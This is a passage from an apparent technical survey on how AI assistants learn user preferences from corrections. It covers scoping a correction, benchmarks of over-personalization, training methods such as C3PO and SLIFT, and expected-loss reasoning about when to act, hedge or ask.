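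The flight choices also provide cleaner evidence than the manager's corrections. The researchers drew the flights at random, so a cheap flight was no more likely to be short than long, and a few choices could distinguish a preference for cheap flights from a preference for short ones. The manager's corrections tend to change precision and brevity together, so an assistant may learn less from five of them than from one well-chosen pair of flights.

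A user who chooses among three flights has only three possible replies, so the Bayesian Assistant can work out exactly what each one implies about the user's weights, whereas the manager could have typed anything. A tester could simulate managers with known weights on precision, brevity and caution, show an assistant their corrections and score its next sentence. But calculating the best possible score would require a likelihood for every correction those managers might have made, and the result would be only as reliable as those likelihoods. A workable compromise is to have each simulated manager choose among three prepared sentences. This allows an exact comparison with the best possible score but loses the free wording that makes real corrections informative.

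## Deciding how widely the lesson applies

An assistant can correctly identify what a user cares about but misjudge where that preference applies. Even if the manager cares about precision, she may want exact figures in the monthly report and round ones in messages to colleagues. Her correction is direct evidence only about the report, so the assistant has to judge how much of her other work it applies to.

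### Clues to scope

Several things can help the assistant judge this:

- *The task.* Decimals help a reader compare one month with the next, so a wish for them probably extends to quarterly reports, which serve the same purpose, and probably not to speeches.
- *The reader.* If the report goes to a finance director who checks every figure, the preference may really be his. It would then apply to anything he reads, and lapse when the report goes to someone else.
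- *The stakes.* The manager may insist on exact figures only where a mistake would be expensive, as in a statement to investors.
- *The wording.* "Always" and "from now on" suggest a wide scope, "this time" a narrow one, and "in this project" something in between.
- *Repetition across contexts.* The same correction in a report, a message and a budget suggests a general preference.

Zhou and colleagues' TellOnce system for coding agents relies mainly on the user's wording to decide how widely a correction applies. If a user who normally wants short answers writes "be detailed this time", TellOnce keeps the stored preference, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. A ban on new dependencies "in this project" becomes a project rule the first time the user states it. If the scope is still unclear after TellOnce has looked back through the conversation, it creates no lasting rule. "No,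 sales fell 3.6%" has no wording that indicates scope, so TellOnce would probably learn nothing about decimals from it.

Even a correction that says "always" has unstated limits. A manager who writes "always give one decimal place" on a sales report still wants the number of employees written as 212, not 212.0.

Repeated corrections help most when they come from different contexts. In the invented example below, the assistant considers three possible scopes for the manager's wish for decimals. The table is based on an assumed 80% chance that she corrects a rounded figure in next month's report if her preference covers that report, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. For a message, the chances are 70% and 10%. The first is lower than for the report because people are less careful with messages.

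| Evidence so far | This month's report only | All sales reports | Everything she writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first correction | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| She makes the same change next month | 3% | 61% | 36% |
| She then leaves "about 4%" in a message | 4% | 80% | 16% |
| Or she changes it to "3.6%" | 1% | 19% | 80% |

The second correction almost rules out a one-off request. But "all sales reports" and "everything she writes" predict it equally well, so the odds between them stay at 5 to 3. Ten more corrected reports wouldn't change those odds, but a single message changes them a lot.

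### Training a lesson to stay within its scope

C3PO, the method that Stephan and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to train a model on one sentence of feedback without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The name stands for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization. One of their examples asks the model to answer specific Python questions with code alone and no explanation. The method turns this into training data in four steps:

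1. GPT-4 lists categories of request where the feedback might apply, such as questions about data structures.
2. In each category, GPT-4 writes *in-scope* requests, where the feedback does apply, and *near-scope* requests, which look related but should get the usual answer. Asking for a queue class in Python is in scope. Asking whether Python or Julia is more popular is near scope.
3. The method adds *out-of-scope* requests from a general collection, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
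4. The model answers all the requests without seeing the feedback. For the in-scope ones, it then revises its answer to follow the feedback.

Training minimizes a combined loss:

total loss = preference loss (in scope) + *λ*₁ × copying loss (out of scope) + *λ*₂ × copying loss (near scope)

The preference loss teaches the model to favour the revised answer over the original one:

preference loss = log(1 + growth of the original answer / growth of the revised answer)

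*Growth* is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability before training. It starts at 1 for both the revised and the original answer, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, the loss falls to log 1.25, or 0.22. The copying loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to its old answer, so it rises when the model drifts on requests that the feedback doesn't concern. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how strongly training penalizes this drift.

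The researchers tested C3PO on a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 pieces of feedback, half of which GPT-4 had written. They scored how much better the new answers followed the feedback than the old ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. For near-scope and out-of-scope requests, where the answers should not change, they used the size of the change in either direction.

| Method | Improvement in scope | Change elsewhere |
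|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training to copy the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus copying old answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Preference loss alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The reported 30% cut in overgeneralization compares C3PO with putting the feedback in the prompt. On these averages, the change in behavior where the feedback didn't apply fell by 0.35, or 70% of its original size, so the 30% is probably a difference in percentage points. But C3PO also improved behavior less where the feedback did apply, by 0.563 compared with 0.677 for the prompt. The copying losses mattered, because training on the preference loss alone did worse on both measures.

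One model can also hold two lessons. For each of ten pairs, the researchers trained the two lessons separately and added the resulting parameter changes together, with almost no loss on either measure. They did not test combining more than two lessons.

C3PO depends on feedback that already indicates its scope. GPT-4 can write sensible near-scope requests for a rule about Python questions. But given only the manager's correction, it would have to guess whether the correction applies to a request for a speech, and C3PO would then train the model on that guess.

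Researchers have since tried to train models on ordinary replies, which rarely come as clear rules. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIFT, a method that splits each reply into parts and compares each part with the original request. A part is a *fix* if every fully valid answer to the request would have to satisfy it, and the model learns it as default behaviour. A part is a *refinement* if it only picks out some of the valid answers. The model learns nothing from a part that gives no reliable direction. In the manager's reply, "fell" is a fix and the decimal place is a refinement.

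SLIFT uses refinements to train a separate component that takes the request and a draft answer, then either leaves the draft unchanged or specifies what to change. In logs of real conversations, 18% to 19% of the parts of users' replies were fixes and 43% to 44% were refinements. An assistant that turned every part into a default would therefore be wrong most of the time.

SLIFT's performance dropped most when the researchers removed the training examples in which the right decision was to leave the draft alone. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 69.7 to 57.6. Sending fixes and refinements through the same component lowered the score by only about two points. These tests measure general quality, though, and none directly measures whether a refinement from one context turned up in another.

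### Why a test needs two scores

Suppose a tester tells four assistants that the manager prefers decimals, then asks them to write reports, where the preference applies, and speeches, where it doesn't. The figures are invented.

| Assistant | Uses decimals in reports | Uses decimals in speeches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies the preference | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never applies it | 0% | 0% | 0 |
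| Applies it cautiously | 60% | 5% | 55 |
| Usually judges correctly | 90% | 15% | 75 |

The first assistant would rank highest in a test that used only reports, even though it can't identify when the preference applies, and the second would rank highest in a test that used only speeches. The difference between the two columns shows the weaknesses of both assistants.

Scoring each matched pair as a whole shows how often the assistant gets both members right, which averages still leave uncertain. If a user wants decimals in reports but not in speeches, an assistant that uses them in 80% of reports and 20% of speeches could get both members right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs, depending on whether its mistakes fall on the same pairs.

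### How often models misapply a preference

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, used formal letters to test whether models apply a user's preferences where they suit the letter and leave them out where they don't. They wrote profiles of ten imaginary users, each with about 152 facts and preferences, and asked models to write for those users in 39 situations, such as settling a discrepancy with the tax authority. Five preferences in each profile were about expression, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. Three annotators decided which preferences suited which letter, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. Another language model then judged whether each letter reflected each preference, agreeing with people on 89% of a sample.

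| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 26.5 |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 86.1% | 60.3% | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 68.2% | 13.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.4% | 74.3% | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 58.0% | 10.7 |
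| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 82.9% | 84.6% | −1.8 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences more often also misapply them more often. The comparison between models supports this only weakly. Six of the ten applied between 86% and 89% of the suitable preferences, yet their misuse ranged from 41% to 86%, and much of the overall trend comes from Mistral 7B, which had low rates of both. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning gives better evidence. In both model families tested this way, reasoning raised both appropriate use and misuse.

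All ten models could list every preference when asked, so they had not forgotten them. The researchers had also kept the cases easy by excluding anything people might disagree about. Few people would want emojis in a letter to a financial adviser, but it is less clear whether they would want a decimal place in a message to a colleague.

The PairPref test, which Lu and colleagues ran on newer models, is harder because a model can't tell from the request alone whether the preference applies. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. She has plenty of credit on her wristband in the first situation, but only enough for the self-service urn in the second. The pairs vary eight kinds of circumstance, including company, time, money and who will benefit.

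Each model took the test twice, first choosing among four prepared replies and then writing its own. Choosing at random among the prepared replies would get both situations right 12.5% of the time. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Both right when choosing | Both right when writing | Preference used in both when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
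| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply in both coffee situations. But when it wrote its own answer for the second, it advised the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. This answer still tried to satisfy the user's preference, which the model should have set aside.

The two success rates aren't strictly comparable, because the written answers had to be separately judged suitable for the situation, and the researchers excluded answers that hedged between two options. Some answers also match a preference by coincidence. But even among pairs where a model chose correctly both times, it used the preference in both written answers 71.8% to 92.2% of the time. A tester who relied on multiple choice would overestimate how often an assistant uses a preference when it writes.

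### Where the misuse comes from

One possible cause is that memory systems supply preferences irrelevant to the request. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,700 items based on the long conversation histories of 20 speakers. The items check for three faults: bringing up the user's details when they are irrelevant, agreeing with her too readily, and giving similar answers to different questions. The researchers tested six older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with four memory systems and with none. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

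Two observations suggest why. The memory systems retrieved entries even for completely unrelated questions, apparently because they seldom return nothing. The models then gave each word of the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as they gave each word of the question. (Attention measures how strongly one part of the input feeds into the processing of another.) This pattern fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove that heavy attention to memory caused the misuse.

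OP-Bench rewards only restraint, so a model with no memory is bound to do well. The researchers therefore also tested recall with a separate benchmark, LoCoMo. With GPT-4o-mini, the Mem0 system scored only 6.1 out of 100 on recall but lowered the OP-Bench score by 44%, while plain retrieval of past text scored 48.7 and lowered it by 33%. Misuse of memory is therefore not simply a result of remembering more.

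Poor retrieval can't explain the results of BenchPreS or PairPref either, because both put the memories directly into the prompt. In PairPref, a classifier that checked whether the preference was relevant to the topic marked it as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. The classifier was right about the topic, since both questions were about coffee, but a preference doesn't necessarily apply to every question on the same topic.

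To find where models go wrong, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, compared what models decided about a preference with what they then wrote, using BenchPreS and another benchmark, RPEval. When Gemma 4 31B only had to label each BenchPreS preference "apply" or "suppress", it correctly suppressed 99% of the unsuitable ones. When it only had to write the letter, the same preferences leaked into it, with an average score of 9.44 on a leakage scale from 1 to 10.

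The researchers then asked models to label the preferences and write the answer in one go. If a model labelled a preference correctly but used it wrongly, the fault would lie in the writing. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, models more often chose the wrong label and then followed it in the answer. Ministral 8B labelled 84% of unsuitable BenchPreS preferences correctly when labelling was its only task, but 19% when it also had to write the answer.

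To find out why, they measured how strongly each model leaned towards applying a preference:

decision score = log(probability of "apply") − log(probability of "suppress")

The researchers compared three prompts: one for labels only, one for labels followed by a fixed phrase, and one for labels followed by a personalized answer. Requesting the fixed phrase made little difference or lowered the score. Requesting a personalized answer raised it in every combination, even though the researchers measured it before the model had written anything. They call this *apply bias*. For Ministral 14B on BenchPreS, the score rose by 2.44, which multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 11.5. That would raise a preference's chance of getting that label from 10% to 56%.

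The models could still distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before. Suitable ones still tended to score higher, but the scores of both kinds had risen, so the models labeled more of the unsuitable ones as suitable. Subtracting the average rise from the scores corrected many of these errors, as it should if the rise caused them. The share of unsuitable BenchPreS preferences that Ministral 14B labeled correctly rose from 62% to 85%. The correction requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which most users of commercial models don't have.

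Apply bias would also account for the gap in PairPref between choosing a reply and writing one. However, Jang and colleagues tested only open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and nobody has measured the bias in a model such as Claude Opus 5.

### Storing a lesson narrowly or broadly

If the assistant records a correction too narrowly, the user has to repeat it. For example, if it notes "one decimal place in the monthly sales report" and the manager wants decimals in all her financial documents, she will have to correct the quarterly report and the budget too. If it records the correction too broadly, it will also put decimals in her speech, where she doesn't want them.

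The assistant also learns more from a missing decimal than from an unwanted one. The user corrects a missing decimal, which shows the assistant that the preference applies in the new context too. An unwanted decimal may not seem worth correcting, in which case the assistant gets no feedback and keeps adding them. This is a reason to start with a narrow scope and widen it as corrections arrive.

The assistant should also consider how bad each mistake would be. In the earlier table, after two corrected reports there was a 36% chance that the manager wanted decimals in everything. Storing that as a general preference is worthwhile only if having to repeat a correction would bother her more than 0.64 / 0.36, or about 1.8, times as much as an unwanted decimal. That is unlikely for a speech to the staff and more plausible for a budget, where an extra decimal does no harm. A joking tone could ruin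 a letter to a court, so the assistant should either have much stronger evidence before applying that kind of preference more widely, or ask.

An assistant can avoid part of this choice by storing lessons broadly and deciding whether each one applies when a new task comes up. Researchers have tested several ways to do this.

Filtering memories by their similarity to the request is a crude way to decide where a lesson applies. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on seven models. The rate at which memories from one area of life affected answers about another fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but the models also failed to use helpful memories 71.3% of the time, up from 23.3%. Grouping the memories under headings such as health, finance and family reduced the effect across areas by only 8.8 percentage points, but it slightly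 improved the use of helpful memories. The headings work best when a memory clearly belongs to one area, but a preference for decimals could belong to several.

Telling the model to be selective worked well on BenchPreS. With that instruction, Gemini 3 Pro applied 12.8% of the unsuitable preferences, down from 86.5%, and still applied 84.9% of the suitable ones. GPT-5.2 improved less, from 41.0% to 21.5%. On PairPref, a stricter prompt helped GPT-6 Astra get both written answers right in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9%, but it still used the preference in both situations 54.0% of the time. An instruction to be selective makes it easy to rule out jokes in a tax letter, but inferring from the credit on a wristband that a coffee preference no longer applies takes another step.

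Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing memories between retrieval and writing. The methods that reduced misuse most, by up to 20.0%, also tended to lower recall, by up to 8.5%. The methods that left recall intact reduced misuse by at most 6.7%.

In a small test with real corrections, Zhou and colleagues found that giving coding agents only the relevant rules worked no better than giving them the full list. Agents followed 54.0% of the applicable preferences with the short list and 55.0% with the full one. They followed 70.1% when each rule came with a statement of when it applied and a check on the finished work. The test counted only failures to follow applicable preferences, so it didn't measure whether agents also applied rules to tasks where the rules didn't belong.

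Jang and colleagues had the most success when the model labeled each preference in one call, then wrote the answer in a second call with those labels in its prompt. The table compares this with asking for the answer directly, using leakage scores from 1 to 10.

| Model | BenchPreS, direct | BenchPreS, separate | Implied preferences, direct | Implied preferences, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 9.33 | 2.71 | 6.93 | 5.98 |
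| Ministral 14B | 9.04 | 3.32 | 7.31 | 6.22 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 9.51 | 1.84 | 6.21 | 5.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.44 | 1.06 | 6.77 | 4.93 |

On BenchPreS, leakage almost disappeared for the best model, and the answers reflected suitable preferences about as well as before or better. The last two columns cover the part of RPEval where the model has to gather the user's preferences from earlier conversation, and the gain there was much smaller. The assistant has to gather the manager's wish for decimals in the same way. Until she states it outright, a separate decision step will probably help her less than it did on BenchPreS, so the assistant has more reason to apply the lesson only to sales reports.

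## Choosing whether to act, hedge or ask

When next month's figures arrive, the assistant has to write a sentence without being certain that the manager wants decimals. It can act on its best guess, act on it and tell her what it assumed, or ask her first. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

### Comparing expected losses

The *expected loss* of an option is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The earlier calculation from the manager's wording gave a 63% chance that she wants exact figures. Suppose a rounded figure has a loss of 4 if she wanted an exact one, because she has to look it up and correct the report again. Unwanted decimals have a loss of 1, and a question that settles the matter has a loss of 0.5. The second column below uses these numbers. The other two use a loss of 3 for unwanted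 decimals, which might apply if the report goes on a crowded slide.

| Option | 63% chance, unwanted decimals cost 1 | 63% chance, unwanted decimals cost 3 | 96% chance, unwanted decimals cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the figure | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use decimals | 0.37 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first case the assistant should use decimals, even though it has a 37% chance of being wrong. In the second it should ask. In the third, after the manager's later edit raises the probability to 96%, it should use decimals.

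With the higher loss, asking is best whenever the probability is between 12.5% and 83%. This range narrows as the loss from asking grows. If each question caused the manager a loss of more than about 1.7, the assistant should never ask, however uncertain it was.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the manager ignores the question, so the assistant has to guess anyway. In the second case, the expected loss from asking is then 0.5 + (0.3 × 1.1), or 0.83, which is still lower than the expected loss from guessing straight away.

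The answer may also be useful more than once. If the manager would tolerate unwanted decimals in 12 monthly reports without complaining, with a loss of 1 per report, using decimals has an expected loss of 0.37 × 12, or about 4.4. Asking one question at the start would lose much less. An assistant that considers only the current report will therefore ask too rarely about recurring preferences.

### Stating the assumption while acting

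The assistant can also write "Sales rose 2.3%" and add the note "I've used one decimal place, as in your last correction." Suppose reading the note adds a loss of 0.1, but the note reduces the loss from unwanted decimals from 3 to 1 because the manager can fix them with a short reply. The expected loss is then 0.1 + (0.37 × 1), or 0.47, which is slightly lower than the loss from asking and less than half the loss from using decimals without a note. The manager also has a finished report while she decides.

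This works only if she sees the note before the mistake does any harm. If the assistant will send the report directly to investors, the note won't reduce the harm, so the assistant should ask her before sending it.

### Choosing a question

A useful question is one that the competing explanations answer differently. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the manager wants decimals, a 25% chance that she wants fewer words and a 25% chance that she just dislikes "about". For simplicity, assume that she cares about only one of these. The assistant could show her two drafts and ask which she prefers:

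| Drafts | If she wants decimals | If she wants fewer words | If she dislikes "about" | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sales rose about 2%" or "Sales rose 2.3%" | Second | Second | Second | 0 |
| "Sales rose 2%" or "Sales rose 2.3%" | Second | Either | Either | 0.3 |
| "Sales rose 2%" or "Sales rose about 2.3%" | Second | First | First | 1.0 |

The last column shows the *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty:

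information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. To calculate it, multiply each explanation's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add the results and reverse the sign. The entropy here is 1.5 bits. With the last pair, the manager is equally likely to choose either draft. If she chooses the second, one explanation is left and the entropy is 0 bits. If she chooses the first, two equally likely explanations are left and the entropy is 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, so the gain is 1 bit, the most that any question with two answers can provide.

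The middle pair isolates precision, like the variants that differ in one dimension, but it is less informative here. A manager who doesn't care about precision might pick either draft, so choosing the second doesn't prove that she wants decimals. If she could also answer "no preference", this pair would also provide 1 bit.

Suppose she chooses "Sales rose 2%" from the last pair. The assistant still doesn't know whether she wants fewer words or dislikes "about", but it would write the same sentence either way, so it has no reason to ask again yet. *VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring people's values from a few survey answers, similarly chooses the question whose answer should best predict the responses that matter later, even if another question would reveal more about the person overall. It stops when the expected benefit of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the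 first question's.

### Methods that use language models

In 2023, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, used expected information gain to improve a language model's questions. They had noticed that models could write relevant questions but were poor at picking informative ones. Their method divides the work:

1. GPT-4 proposes eight yes/no questions about a list of products.
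2. For each question and product, GPT-4 judges whether "yes" or "no" would be consistent with the product's description.
3. A formula uses these judgements to calculate the expected entropy after each question, and the program asks the question with the lowest.
4. After the answer, the program rules out the products that don't fit, and the process starts again.

With ten equally likely products, a question that splits them five and five provides 1 bit of information, while one that singles out one product provides only 0.47. In a test on 150 shopping tasks with ten products each, with GPT-4 playing the shopper, the method found the right product more often after three questions than two simpler ways of prompting GPT-4 did after four.

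The method assumes that exactly one product is right and that every question has a yes or no answer, which is rarely true of preferences about writing. Similar ideas have since spread to other problems. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025), for example, looks for the best language model for a task by choosing test questions on which the leading candidates disagree.

The most direct successor is CAPE, which Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. It handles 15 possible preferences at once, although a typical user in their test cares about only two to four. CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples, so one answer can change the probabilities of preferences that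 CAPE never asks about. It then asks the questions with the highest expected information gain.

With five questions per user, answers based on CAPE's profiles matched 80.8% of what simulated users wanted, compared with 68.5% for a model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to ask questions by trial and error. CAPE's preference model has only about 12,000 parameters. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE asked them different next questions 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the larger model.

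Most of CAPE's advantage came from knowing which preferences occur together, and choosing questions adaptively saved only about one more question per user. For the sales report, this suggests that knowing what other managers who want decimals also tend to want may help more than refining the choice of questions. But the simulated users answered briefly and truthfully, and real managers may not know what they want until they see a draft.

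### What people want when a preference is in doubt

Expected loss depends on how bad each outcome would be, which an assistant can only estimate. A study by Meta researchers in October 2026 instead asked people directly which replies they preferred. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three states of a preference. It is *established* if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, *uncertain* if the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, and *revised* if newer evidence has replaced it. In the paper's example, a user first prefers savoury food. Her visits to bakeries then cast doubt on this, and she later mentions that she now likes sweet things.

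They also define five strategies for replying:

- *Exploit* means acting directly on the preference, for example by recommending a savoury galette.
- *Elicit* means asking for missing information, such as whether she wants something substantial or something lighter.
- *Confirm* means checking that the preference still holds.
- *Hedge* means offering several options without committing to one.
- *Recalibrate* means dropping the old preference because of the new evidence.

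The researchers showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages, with three annotators for each, and asked them to choose between replies that used different strategies. The table shows how often they preferred each strategy.

| State of the preference | Exploit | Elicit | Confirm | Hedge | Recalibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
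| Revised | 6.2% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 26.2% |

People clearly wanted the assistant to act on an established preference, and the researchers counted only that as acceptable. When the preference was uncertain, people were divided almost equally between eliciting it, confirming it and hedging, so the researchers accepted all three. They also accepted recalibrating when a preference had been revised.

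After one correction, the manager's preference for decimals is uncertain, and people in that state preferred direct action only 8.5% of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first column of the expected-loss table, where the assistant should act at 63%, because the study's uncertain state covers every degree of doubt and the results don't show how people's choices change with how serious a mistake would be. The study also didn't include acting while stating the assumption as a separate strategy, so it doesn't show how people would rate it.

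### What models do instead

Dey and colleagues then tested eight models on 25,006 turns of conversation with 250 invented users. Four models were commercial (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1) and four were open (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo-3-7B). Each model first chose among four prepared replies, two of them acceptable, and then wrote its own.

| State of the preference | Acceptable strategy when choosing | Acceptable strategy when writing | Exploit as main strategy when writing |
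|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% | 59% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% | 52% |

Guessing would score 50% when choosing, so the first column of percentages somewhat overstates the models' ability. If they identified some answers correctly and guessed the rest, a score of 82.4% would mean they identified about 65%, still far above the 36.9% they scored when writing. Picking one of the five strategies at random would have been acceptable 60% of the time for uncertain preferences and 80% for revised ones. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 62% and 68%.

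The models fell so far below random choice on revised preferences because they usually acted on the old preference. Exploit was the most common main strategy in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and state. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7 with revised preferences, which elicited in 36% of replies and exploited in 34%. When researchers told the models which strategy to use, the models used it on 95% of turns, so they were able to write replies using the other strategies but didn't choose to. PairPref showed a similar gap between choosing and writing in newer models, including GPT-6 Astra.

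The scoring may exaggerate how often models guessed silently. It counted only the main strategy in each reply, and many replies that acted on a preference also included a question or a hedge. A reply that used decimals and ended with "Would you rather have round figures?" could count as a failure. Even so, when people classified the faults in the models' replies, the most common fault for uncertain preferences was failing to ask for missing information (38.8%).

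### Prompts that failed and training that helped

Dey and colleagues tried five ways of improving the models' choices without training:

- They explained the strategies and when to use each one.
- They supplied an accurate record of the user's preferences.
- They told the model to reason about the state of the preference before replying.
- They gave examples of good replies in each state.
- They generated five replies and picked the best.

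None of these helped consistently in all three states. The record of preferences and the choice among five replies had almost no effect. The examples worked best. They raised the share of acceptable strategies by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones. The prompts mostly made the models more cautious overall, so the models hedged even when the user had already said what she wanted.

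The models did have information about the state of the preference. Simple probes of the internal activity of four open models identified the state 80.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They also identified the strategy the model was about to use 70.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% for guessing. But the two signals were almost unrelated, and removing or strengthening the signal for the state barely changed the models' strategies.

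The researchers therefore trained the models to connect the two:

reward = (strategy score + acceptance + quality) / 3 − 0.1 × mismatch

The first three terms score the finished reply on whether its strategy was acceptable, whether a simulated user accepted the reply, and how well it was written. The *mismatch* is the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities. The first is a probe's estimate, taken as the model begins to write, of how likely the model is to use each strategy. The second is how often people preferred each strategy in that state.

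Before training, the four models used an acceptable strategy in 48.0% of replies on average. Training on only the first three terms raised this to 55.5%, and adding the mismatch term raised it to 65.5%. The simulated user's acceptance rate improved less, from 43.5% with the first three terms to 48.0% with all four. The acceptance rate is probably the better measure of progress, because people's choices among the strategies determined both the training target and which strategies the test counted as acceptable. The mismatch term also helped the models with unfamiliar users. The acceptance rate was 7.5 points lower on the test than on conversations like those in training before the term was added, and 5.0 points lower afterward.

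### Too many questions and too many guesses

Asking about everything is not a good solution either. If the manager's report involves ten doubtful preferences and each question carries a penalty of 0.5, asking about all of them adds up to 5, more than the penalty for wrongly rounding the figure. The later questions may also annoy her more than the first. Dey and colleagues treat asking about a settled preference as an error called *over-probing*. When a preference was established, their annotators preferred eliciting or confirming only 4.4% of the time.

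Asking questions can make the answer worse. Bose and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which 29% of models' attempts to find out what a user wanted led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer would have. An irrelevant question takes up the user's time, and the model may then give too much weight to the user's reply.

The harm from silent guesses is harder to see, because the user may not realize that the assistant made a choice. If it leaves out a caveat because it thinks the manager likes short reports, nothing in the report shows her that the caveat is missing, so she may never correct it. A sensible compromise is to ask about the one or two preferences that would change the work most, mention the other important assumptions in a line or two, and follow ordinary practice for the rest. In the earlier test with coloured blocks, neither GPT-5.1 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro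 was this selective.

### Guidance from developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how their models should interpret users' intentions. OpenAI revised its version, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. But according to a passage of the Spec quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's ability to choose for herself. The model may point out something she could regret, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

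According to Mowshowitz, the Spec tells models to cover the different readings of an ambiguous request where possible, and to check with the user when she might not endorse the request on reflection. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the new section on context, describes several rules that bear directly on corrections:

- A request made in one situation does not become a lasting preference unless the user says so.
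- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- Inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.
- When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the recipient's bank details have changed. Minimizing expected loss leads to the same policy, since paying a fraudster does far more harm than asking a question. The first rule is stricter than the calculations here. An assistant that followed it literally would not save a preference for decimals after the correction "No, sales fell 3.6%", and perhaps not even after several similar edits. It could still treat these corrections as evidence when it writes the next report. OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model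 Spec", as KIberblick also reports.

Anthropic's guidance, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what a user wants. It separates three layers of intent. *Immediate desires* are what the user is asking for now, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". *Final goals* are the reasons behind the request. *Background desiderata* are unstated standards the answer should meet, such as staying in the programming language the user is already using. Askell and colleagues also warn against hedging everything and say that excessive caution has real downsides.

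In the sales example, the manager's immediate desire is a corrected sentence, and her final goal is probably a report she can rely on, so the assistant should also check the paragraph that explains the supposed rise. Her preference for decimals, if she has one, is a background desideratum. Askell and colleagues note that users might not mention such standards even when asked about their goals. If asked "What do you want from this report?", the manager might not mention decimals, but seeing "Sales rose 2%" and "Sales rose about 2.3%" side by side would at least give her specific options to react to.
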